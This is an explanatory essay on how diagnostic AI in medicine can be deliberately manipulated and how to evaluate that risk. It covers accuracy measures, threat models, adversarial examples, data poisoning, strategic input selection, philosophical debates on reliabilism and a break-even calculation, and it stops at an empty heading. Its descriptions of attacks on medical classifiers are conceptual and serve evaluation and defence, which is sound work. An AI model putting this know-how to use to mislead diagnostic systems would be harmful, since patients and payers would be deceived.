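# Deliberate manipulation of diagnostic AI in medicine and how to evaluate for it

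## Diagnostic AI, its accuracy measures and deliberate manipulation

Diagnostic AI is software that infers a disease, its likelihood or its urgency from images, records, measurements or conversation. Hospitals and screening programmes use it to grade photographs of the retina or to flag patients who may be developing a dangerous infection, and some products now interact with patients at home. Developers usually evaluate a system by measuring how often it is right on a set of test cases, often alongside clinicians who judge the same cases. Nobody tries to fool the software in these tests, but somebody might in ordinary use, because diagnoses help decide payments, prescriptions and drug approvals, and people with a stake in those decisions can sometimes alter the system's input. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such interference, is older than most of these medical products.

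### Kinds of diagnostic AI

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a category or a score. The Berlin company Vara makes one for mammograms, which are breast X-rays. In September 2026 it obtained a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for a mode that reports clearly normal examinations without a radiologist looking at them. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, all other examinations still go to at least one radiologist, and the certificate covers only organised screening, not women who come with symptoms.

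A risk score is a number computed from the vital signs, laboratory results, medication and notes in a patient's records. One current example is used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), it originated in a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and was first deployed in 2023. Bayesian Health (2026), the company behind it, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it 510(k) clearance in May 2026, which means the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The software runs continuously on every hospitalised patient's record and alerts staff before any clinician suspects sepsis.

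Language models, programs that produce text in response to text, increasingly accept images too. Given a doctor's notes and a scan, such a model can list possible diagnoses with reasons. Google's MedGemma, a family of openly released models from 2025, takes both medical text and images, but it is a base for developers to build on, not a finished clinical product. Responsibility for these devices is in dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance.

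A triage chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how soon to seek care and from whom. Nolla Derm, an app that Utah approved for a pilot in 2026, is similar but also treats patients. After a 15-minute questionnaire and a face scan, it either prescribes for acne on its own or refers uncertain cases to a clinician. According to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*, a health professional approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, and weekly reviews follow. The patient supplies every input directly, without a nurse or technician.

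How much a wrong output matters depends on who sees it next. In the post announcing its certificate, Vara distinguishes tools that mark a region for the radiologist to check, tools that also grade how suspicious the region is, and autonomous systems, which report a case in the radiologist's place. The first two only advise the radiologist. The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine in April 2018. This system, IDx-DR, examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care.

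Many newer systems act alone on some outputs and advise on the rest. In a study summarised in HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues ran a skin cancer system at two hospital sites, with 8,391 patients on its autonomous pathway. The software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other without clinician review, and sent high-risk cases to a dermatologist working remotely. Vara's new mode divides cases in a similar way. In both systems, a doctor still sees a false "disease" result but not a false "normal" one, so a person who wanted to hide a disease would face less scrutiny than one who wanted to feign it.

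### The accuracy measures

Researchers score a diagnosis by comparing it with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, a laboratory culture, a period of follow-up, or the judgement of a panel of experts. *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature* defines the accuracy of a diagnostic test as its level of agreement with the current "gold standard", and notes that this standard is typically impractical in everyday care, which is why a substitute is needed. The standard can also be unreliable. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks. If the reference standard is one expert's reading, a score of 95% means that the diagnoses matched that expert's in 95% of cases.

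Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Average accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct on a test set meant to represent ordinary cases.

When a disease is rare, a test with high sensitivity and specificity can still have a low positive predictive value. Retinal Physician gives company figures of 92% to 93% sensitivity and 89% to 94% specificity for an autonomous retinal system made by AEYE Health. At round values of 92% and 90%, a test of 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, would correctly flag 92 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Of the 1,082 people with a positive result, 92 would be ill, a positive predictive value of 8.5%. The table compares this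 with the same imagined model at a stricter cut-off (its figures are invented for illustration) and with a program that calls everyone healthy.

| In 10,000 people, 100 of them sick | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off | Calls everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 92 | 80 | 0 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 297 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% | 100% |
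| Positive predictive value | 8.5% | 21.2% | undefined |
| Average accuracy | 90.0% | 96.8% | 99.0% |

The useless program has the best average accuracy, so researchers seldom report that figure alone for a rare disease. A claim that a system is "97% accurate" means little unless the reader knows how common the disease was in the test set.

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the test. In symbols, with *p* for prevalence,

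PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Sepsis shows how much prevalence can affect positive predictive value. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis at 2% to 4% across acute care and 20% to 40% among patients whom a clinician already suspects of having it. A test with the sensitivity and specificity of the loose cut-off would have a positive predictive value of about 22% at a prevalence of 3% and about 80% at 30%. If the same software were used across acute care, nearly four in five of its alarms would be false.

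Most systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under that curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The loose and strict columns of the table could both come from one model with one AUROC. AUROC is useful for comparing models because it does not change with prevalence, but for the same reason a hospital cannot use it alone to work out how many false alarms to expect.

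### How researchers compare software with clinicians

A typical comparison starts with a set of cases already diagnosed by the reference standard. The software scores each case, clinicians who do not know the answers judge the same cases, and the researchers check both against the standard. A clinician's yes-or-no judgements give a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values, while the software's scores give a whole curve. A fair comparison therefore holds one measure fixed, for example at the clinicians' average specificity, and compares the other. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the expert clinician as the benchmark that diagnostic algorithms are supposed to reach.

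The design of a diagnostic accuracy study affects its results. A study that needs 500 diseased cases at 1% prevalence would have to recruit about 50,000 people, so researchers commonly assemble a set in which disease is far more frequent than in practice. The measured sensitivity and specificity can still apply in practice if the chosen cases are typical, but the positive predictive value will not. Clinicians in such a study may also see an image without the history and earlier scans they would have at work. Reporting standards are meant to make researchers disclose these choices. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains that STARD 2015, a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, asks for the definitions of the test and the reference standard, the timing of each and the flow of patients through the study. For AI in particular, *Quality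 assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* lists the quality of the input data and the ability to generalise to other settings among the important sources of bias.

Other studies follow the use of AI in live care. PRAIM, the German mammography study behind Vara's certificate, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists chose whether to use the software. It compared clinicians who had AI support with clinicians who did not, so it did not test whether the software alone matches a clinician. The Next Web also points out that PRAIM did not test the autonomous mode that the certificate now permits.

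Both designs rely on inputs that nobody has deliberately manipulated. Archived images date from a time when nobody had a reason to alter them to influence an algorithm, and participants in a screening study mostly want an accurate result. This is reasonable for measuring ordinary performance, but neither design tests how the system performs when inputs are manipulated.

### What counts as manipulation

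Manipulation is a deliberate change to a system's inputs or training data, made to change its output. Diagnostic errors can also have unintended causes. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a photograph of a melanoma benign. A shaky hand may have blurred the picture, which is noise. The clinic may have bought a new camera, or begun to see older patients than those in the training data, which is a shift. Vara lists new hardware, new sites and changing screening ages among the reasons performance drifts after a study ends. If the system also uses a questionnaire, the patient may have forgotten to mention that the mole bled, which is an honest omission. Or the training set may have held few pictures of dark skin, so that the classifier errs more often for people with dark skin, which is bias. It would be manipulation if someone had edited the file to get the answer "benign".

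Accidental and deliberate causes can produce the same mistake, but the distinction matters for evaluation because they distribute errors differently. Noise is not aimed at particular cases, so a large enough sample of ordinary cases will show roughly how much harm it does. A manipulator searches for a change that works and uses it on the cases where the output is worth something. Finlayson and colleagues note that engineered inputs are not random and occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a test that adds random noise to images will mostly miss them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, makes the same distinction and leaves out inaccuracy that arises without an adversary.

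Deliberate manipulation need not be malicious. A patient may exaggerate pain to get a scan she rightly believes she needs, and a doctor may word a note so that an insurer's software approves a treatment. An article in *Science* by Finlayson, Zittrain and others, which Harvard Law School summarised, describes the ways interested parties might influence medical AI as "subtle, impactful, and sometimes ethically ambiguous". Such cases count as manipulation here because a person chose the input for its effect on the output, which is the feature that matters for testing.

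### Threat models and adversarial examples

A threat model states who the manipulator is, what they want, what they can alter and what they know, which makes the question "Can someone fool this system?" precise enough to test. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) organises these details under the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For example, a clinic might earn more when a retinal classifier marks a patient as diseased. Its goal would be to change "healthy" to "diseased" for chosen patients while the system otherwise works as usual. Its staff can edit images before uploading them but cannot alter the training data, and they can see the classifier's verdict but not its internal workings. If the clinic also supplied images for training the next version, the threat model would have to include data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the finished model makes the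 errors the manipulator wants.

White-box and black-box attacks differ in how much the manipulator knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the manipulator has the model's internal parameters, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which changes to an input will affect the output most. In a black-box attack, the manipulator lacks the parameters but can still submit inputs and watch the results, or build a substitute model, attack that, and see whether the altered inputs also mislead the real one. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a gray-box attack, which falls between the two, the manipulator might know a model's design but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge, since anyone who attacks an image classifier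 knows that it takes pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its developers trained it on.

An adversarial example is an input engineered to make a model err, often through a change that people do not notice. For a classifier *f* and an image *x*, the manipulator looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*), while keeping δ within some limit, for instance that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. An early explanation for why such small changes work, which Finlayson and colleagues repeat, is that large parts of these models behave linearly. An image contains many thousands of pixel values, and if each shifts slightly in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up to a large one, although no single pixel looks different to a human eye.

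The idea predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. These filters weighed the words in an email, and a few careful changes could get a message through while leaving it readable. Spammers misspelt words that the filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the text in images. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random patterns to the images to defeat it.

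In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Many later authors treated this as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli criticise that view because it led researchers to rediscover what work on spam filters had already found. In 2018, after the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, Finlayson and colleagues extended the attacks to medical image classifiers. They argued that anyone considering removing doctors from diagnostic decisions must also consider the new opportunities for fraud and harm.

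Biggio and Roli also sketch two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on untouched inputs, but its accuracy falls faster as the simulated attacks grow stronger, until the other becomes the better choice.

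## The argument from higher average accuracy than clinicians

The most common argument for relying on diagnostic software starts from comparisons with doctors on untouched inputs, the condition under which the first of Biggio and Roli's two classifiers looked better. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors owe a patient the most reliable diagnosis available.
2. One source of diagnoses is more reliable than another if it makes fewer errors.
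3. The software makes fewer errors than the clinician.
4. So when the two disagree, the doctor should prefer the software's output.

The first premise is moral, and most of the dispute is about the other two. The second is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. The third is empirical, and its truth varies by product and task.

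Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, illustrate the argument with an example before they criticise it. An oncologist judges a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy, and a medical AI using the same data classifies her as ineligible. Experience indicates that the oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990.

These numbers favour the software even more than they seem to. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that both erred together in *k* of the 1,000 cases. The software was then right and the doctor wrong in 50 − *k* cases, and the reverse happened in 10 − *k*. Among the disagreements, the software was right in a share of

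(50 − *k*) / (60 − 2*k*).

The software would have been right in 83% of disagreements if it and the doctor never erred on the same patient, 90% if they did so five times, and 100% if the doctor also made all of the software's errors. A doctor who always deferred to the software would therefore have been right in at least five out of six disagreements.

Applying this to the next patient assumes that she is like a patient drawn at random from the 1,000. If somebody picked her case because the software gets it wrong, or altered it so that the software would, the five-in-six figure does not apply. Enough such cases would cancel the software's advantage.

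Some philosophers accept the conclusion, at least as a claim about what doctors should believe. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) calls this view the deference approach and discusses two versions. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, although they worry that this violates the principles of patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They find it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the algorithm probably learnt from the opinions of several experts.

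### Results before explanations

The most able defenders of this argument are philosophers who were answering a different worry, that nobody can explain how a deep neural network reaches its output. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, traces the reliabilist position on medical AI to Alex John London, who set it out in 2019. London argues that in machine learning, as in medicine, people find things that work long before they know why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory implied that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, and it took trials to show that the theory was false.

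London therefore wants hospitals to evaluate diagnostic software as they evaluate other interventions, preferably in randomised controlled trials, and not to reject a system that does well just because it is opaque. Choosing a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests, and London thinks anyone who makes that choice has to show what patients gain in return.

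Grote commends London for asking about clinical end points, such as how long and how well patients live, because a gain in diagnostic accuracy may not improve them. London's standard is more demanding than the four-step argument, and a system does not meet it just by beating doctors on a set of archived cases.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar position with a different argument. They argue that using a second algorithm to explain the first, as some critics want, doesn't solve the problem for doctors, because the second algorithm is opaque too. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by software because the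 software usually gets doses right, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

What makes the software reliable, on this account, is more than a test score. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it;
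- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, including experts' judgement of the system.

They put most weight on the last, because medicine depends so heavily on experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief in a reliable algorithm's output is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Physicians can all believe the algorithm and still disagree about how to keep the baby safe. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. They would thus accept something like the first three steps of the argument but deny that a doctor should simply do what the output suggests.

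### Two recent comparisons

The third premise has become easier to defend. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, language models from 2024. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For each of three points in a patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses from the text available at that point. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

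| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases, one physician in 42 and the other in 38. At hospital admission, o1 led the better physician by only two cases, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The scoring was also somewhat subjective, since the two reviewers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

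In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, which is different from making decisions in real time. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Raj Manrai, one of the study's researchers, said that nobody on the team thinks the findings support replacing doctors. Another researcher, Adam Rodman, doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

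None of the six experiments set out to include a deceptive case. Five used written vignettes or published case reports, which are written so that the reader can reach the diagnosis. The sixth used 76 emergency department patients, and some may have lied at triage, but the study did not score such patients separately. If a lie also misled the hospital staff, the diagnosis that the reviewers treated as correct might have been wrong, and a model misled by the same lie would have earned a point.

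The second comparison shows a wider margin, but in a less natural setting. Most tests provide a complete case description, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must request further details from a "gatekeeper", a language model that reveals a finding only when asked. Each visit and test adds to a running cost. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next test. It correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of the cases, compared with 20% for generalist physicians.

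Later reports give a smaller advantage. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) put the system's accuracy at 83%. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) described it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, whereas the 2025 paper had claimed it was four times as accurate.

The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, so a score on them doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary patients, including how often the system would misdiagnose a cold as a rare disease. The gatekeeper withholds findings until the system asks for them, but it is meant to report them truthfully, so a system could excel at asking for missing facts without being able to detect false ones.

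### Errors of an unfamiliar kind

Even if the software does make fewer errors, the second premise treats all errors alike. Rathkopf and Heinrichs dispute it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger classifies photographs and is nearly always right about which ones show a cube, but he occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who heard this would begin to doubt that Roger's beliefs about cubes were ever well justified, even though his error rate has hardly changed. Humphreys thinks people should react the same way when a neural network makes such a mistake.

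Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that how far a model's output justifies a belief depends on the nature and size of its errors as well as their frequency. People can usually ignore the nature and size of human experts' errors, because they are prone to the same sorts of mistakes themselves and have a rough idea of what to expect. They don't have this familiarity with a neural network's errors.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error by two properties, subtlety and radicality. An error is subtle if it results from changes to the input that people either do not notice or think irrelevant to the task, and radical if people would find it radically wrong if they knew the truth. In a famous example, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% probability.

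Strange errors overlap with adversarial examples but are not the same. An image altered to make a classifier mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed is an adversarial example, even though the error is not radical. Strange errors can also occur without deliberate manipulation. Researchers have collected unaltered photographs from the internet that classifiers reliably mislabel in absurd ways. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the medical example of an AI that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions and labels a brain tumour as meningitis because of some obscure pattern in a scan.

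The definition covers less of medicine than one might expect. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong, which seems to exclude their own chemotherapy case and software that only decides whether a retina or a mammogram shows disease. Someone who changes a result from "healthy" to "diseased" for money causes an error that looks ordinary. Subtlety matters more for manipulation, because people who cannot tell from an input that the model is likely to fail on it also have trouble telling that somebody prepared the input to make the model fail.

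A reliabilist might reply by weighting errors according to the harm they do. Mistaking a tumour for meningitis would then count for more than confusing two similar tumours, and the weighted total would still be a kind of error rate. But this only accounts for how serious the observed errors are, whereas Roger's mistake is disturbing because of what it suggests about photographs he has yet to see.

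Humphreys proposes amending reliabilism by limiting how strange a model's errors may be. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs' version, scientists first agree on a measure of how far apart two classifications are, based on their shared judgements of similarity, and then choose a threshold δ. A model that computes the function *g* counts as reliable only if, for every input *X*, *g*(*X*) lies within δ of an accurate description of *X*. The corresponding ethical rule would allow hospitals to deploy only models that meet this condition.

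Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that the condition covers every possible input, and nobody can test them all. They add that developers could claim at most that they have not yet observed an error beyond δ, which is close to what careful developers can claim already. If 10,000 randomly chosen cases produce no strange error, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. This suggests that ordinary patients would rarely encounter such an error, but it does not rule out errors that a determined person could find.

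The other difficulty is that the rule would probably exclude some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. Suppose one model makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases, one of them strange, and another makes 50, none of them strange. Choosing the second would mean 40 more wrong diagnoses to avoid one strange error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs find this hard to justify where accuracy matters more to patients than avoiding strange errors, and conclude that medicine will have to accept such errors for now. This strongly supports the original argument, provided that strange errors stay at 1 in 1,000 cases, which they might not if somebody can produce them on purpose.

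The bound would also do little to prevent errors that are close to the truth. A harmless mole and an early melanoma can look alike, so a measure based on visual similarity might permit the mistake a manipulator wants.

### The clinician and the system together

Most patients receive their diagnosis from a clinician who may have used software. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard therefore object that the combined performance of the clinician and the system is what matters. A less accurate system that doctors understand could help patients more than a very accurate one whose output they ignore or misread.

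Some evidence supports the claim that AI is more accurate than clinicians on average. Brodeur and colleagues report results from an earlier study in which 50 generalist physicians worked on six previously unpublished diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could consult it and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. By these results, a hospital that gave its doctors GPT-4 because it scored 92% alone would have gained about two percentage points.

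A trial of treatment decisions had a different result. Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, describes three groups that worked on five cases drawn from real patients: a chatbot alone, 46 doctors with a chatbot, and 46 doctors with only internet searches and medical references. The doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Brodeur and colleagues, who reused the cases, give median scores of 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with it and 34% for physicians without it. Neither account describes any of the cases as deceptive.

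The newer o1-preview scored 89% on the same five cases, 55 points higher than unaided physicians. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the commentator allenlimd, disputes that this lead shows the model is superior. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. This is weak evidence because it comes from a brief news item.

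The benefit of giving a doctor diagnostic software therefore varies with the task and cannot be inferred from the software's score alone. A reliabilist can accept this. If the doctor and software treat patients together, researchers should measure their joint performance, as London already implies by demanding trials with clinical end points. But the conclusion of the four-step argument no longer follows directly, because it rests on the error rate of the software alone. A hospital could make that error rate directly relevant again by removing the doctor, as autonomous systems do for some patients. It would then also lose any chance that the doctor would notice an altered input, and measuring that chance requires separate experiments.

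The comparison of error rates also assumes that the doctor and the software judge the same information. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, because patients with similar data did best on it. The doctor has heard about the patient's bad experiences with such drugs, which are not in the software's data, and prefers to wait and monitor. What a patient tells a doctor can also be false, if the patient has a reason to mislead.

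Grote raises further objections to reliabilism itself. He argues, against London, that the results of drug trials transfer to new settings much better than those of AI trials. A drug that worked in a trial will often work in a nearby hospital, but a model can fail there because the hospital labels its data differently or uses another camera. One retinal model outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in a Thai hospital it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Grote also cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model can pass a fairly conducted test, yet anyone able to change those details could influence its output without changing the signs of disease.

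He adds that good overall performance may not guarantee reliability in a particular case, just as the average effect of a drug may not show what is best for one patient. He also criticizes computational reliabilism as vague, because Durán and Jongsma do not spell out how to apply their indicators to medical AI or what standard a system should meet. Their formal definition compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that succeeds by luck, so if the earlier system was poor, a slightly better one would qualify as reliable.

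Reliabilists can answer some of these objections. The gap between an average and a single patient exists for every drug, and doctors prescribe drugs anyway, so it cannot be a special reason to distrust software. The transfer problem requires testing at each site and repeated audits, and London asks for validation on varied data sets and continued checks after deployment. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a system's reliability differs between institutions, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Grote himself calls computational reliabilism a promising research programme but not yet a full theory.

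Testing at each site and repeated audits can catch accidental shifts, but they reveal little about inputs that somebody chooses in order to mislead.

### Counting nearby altered cases

A reliabilist could try to meet this problem by also counting the errors a system would have made if somebody had altered its cases. This counterfactual reliabilism differs from the ordinary kind, under which reliability depends only on how often the system was right about the cases it received. Epistemologists have a related condition, called safety, under which a true belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false.

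Let *f* be the system and *x* a case whose true diagnosis is *y*. Let *N*(*x*) contain *x* itself and every altered version of it that a manipulator could produce without changing the patient's actual condition. Then:

- ordinary reliability is the share of cases in which *f*(*x*) = *y*;
- counterfactual reliability is the share of cases in which *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*).

Counterfactual reliability can never be higher than ordinary reliability, and the two measures can produce opposite rankings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI in the chemotherapy example is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, but its answer stays correct under every available alteration in only 700 of them. The oncologist is right in 950 cases, and 900 of those answers stay correct. The AI has higher ordinary reliability, but the oncologist has higher counterfactual reliability. A reliabilist could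 prefer the oncologist on these grounds without appealing to strangeness or asking whether anyone can explain the AI.

The standard must apply to every nearby case rather than to their average. A system that gave the right answer on 999 of 1,000 altered versions of an image would have an excellent average, but a manipulator would need only the remaining one. Durán and Jongsma's robustness analysis is the nearest of their indicators to this standard, but it does not require a system to withstand the worst alteration. The stricter standard raises the first difficulty with the bound on strangeness again, because testers can discover that a system fails on some altered case but can rarely prove that it would withstand them all, except for narrow, mathematically defined kinds of change.

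Counterfactual reliability is also undefined until someone specifies *N*(*x*), which requires a threat model. An invisible change to a scan will not mislead a radiologist reading it, but a well-rehearsed false history may mislead a doctor as easily as a chatbot. The same system could therefore be more reliable than doctors against one manipulator and less reliable against another.

With these qualifications, counting altered cases answers the objection to the second premise. But the third premise then lacks support wherever manipulation is a realistic possibility, because neither the emergency department study nor Microsoft's benchmark measured how software or doctors perform on altered cases. Doctors might do worse than the software on such cases, and a fair comparison would have to give both the same ones.

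Neither software nor doctors could do well on some alterations. If a healthy person can give the same answers as a sick person, the same input belongs to *N*(*x*) for both of them, and no software or doctor with only those answers can be right about both. Telling them apart requires information that the patient does not control, such as the result of a blood test.

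## What an average leaves out when someone chooses the cases

An accuracy figure is an average of the accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind was in the test set, so it holds only for a similar mix of cases. Suppose a system is right on 99.5% of common scans and on 50% of an unusual kind that makes up 1% of the test set. Its average accuracy is 99%, the same as the AI's in Rathkopf and Heinrichs' chemotherapy example. If the unusual kind grew to 10% of the scans, the average would drop below the oncologist's 95% in that example, even with the same software.

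A manipulator changes the mix of cases by looking for inputs on which the system fails, and may not need to edit any of them. Someone with twenty unedited photographs of the same mole could submit the one the classifier labels benign.

Machine learning normally assumes that new cases follow the same distribution as the training data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when people have a stake in the result. In its model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, may alter his input before Jury classifies it, and does so whenever the change costs less than he gains from a favourable result. The paper's example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody reads. The prediction worked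 for the families in the original data because they had no reason to buy books just to get a child admitted.

### The break-even share

Let e_A and e_C be the error rates of the AI and the clinician on ordinary cases, s_A and s_C their error rates on manipulated cases, and *q* the share of all cases that somebody has manipulated. An output is an error if it is wrong about the patient's actual condition, whether or not the mistake is a strange one. The overall error rates are

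- for the AI, (1 − *q*) e_A + *q* s_A;
- for the clinician, (1 − *q*) e_C + *q* s_C.

The AI makes fewer errors only while

(1 − *q*)(e_C − e_A) > *q*(s_A − s_C).

The left side is the AI's advantage on ordinary cases, and the right side is its disadvantage on manipulated ones. If s_A is greater than s_C, the two are equal at the break-even share

*q\** = (e_C − e_A) / [(e_C − e_A) + (s_A − s_C)].

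In the chemotherapy example, e_A is 1% and e_C is 5%. To show how the formula works, assume that manipulation misleads the AI in 90% of attempts and the clinician in 10%. The break-even share is then 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%. In 10,000 cases, 476 of them manipulated, the AI would make about 95 errors on the ordinary cases and 428 on the manipulated ones. The clinician would make about 476 errors on the ordinary cases and 48 on the manipulated ones, so each would make roughly 524 errors in total.

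The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates. The table keeps the ordinary error rates at 1% and 5% and varies the others.

| AI's error rate on manipulated cases | Clinician's error rate on manipulated cases | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 80% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 90% | none |

In the top row, the manipulation always misleads the AI and makes no difference to the clinician, as an invisible change to an image might. In the bottom row, it misleads both equally, so the AI stays more accurate overall unless every case is manipulated. With a four-point lead on ordinary cases, the break-even share is at least 3.8%, which it reaches when manipulation always misleads the AI and never the clinician. A smaller lead lowers the break-even share. If the clinician's error rate on ordinary cases were 2% instead of 5%, error rates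 on manipulated cases of 90% for the AI and 10% for the clinician would give a break-even share of only 1.2%.

Computer scientists have used the same calculation to choose between two models. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) complain that researchers usually test defences on the assumption that either all inputs or none are adversarial. Training a model to resist altered images makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. In one case they cite, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Using published figures for that pair of models, they calculate that the undefended one gives more correct answers as long as fewer than about 17% of inputs are adversarial. A hospital choosing between an accurate AI and a clinician who is harder to fool faces a similar trade-off, but nobody has measured the clinician's performance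 nearly as well.

### Unequal costs

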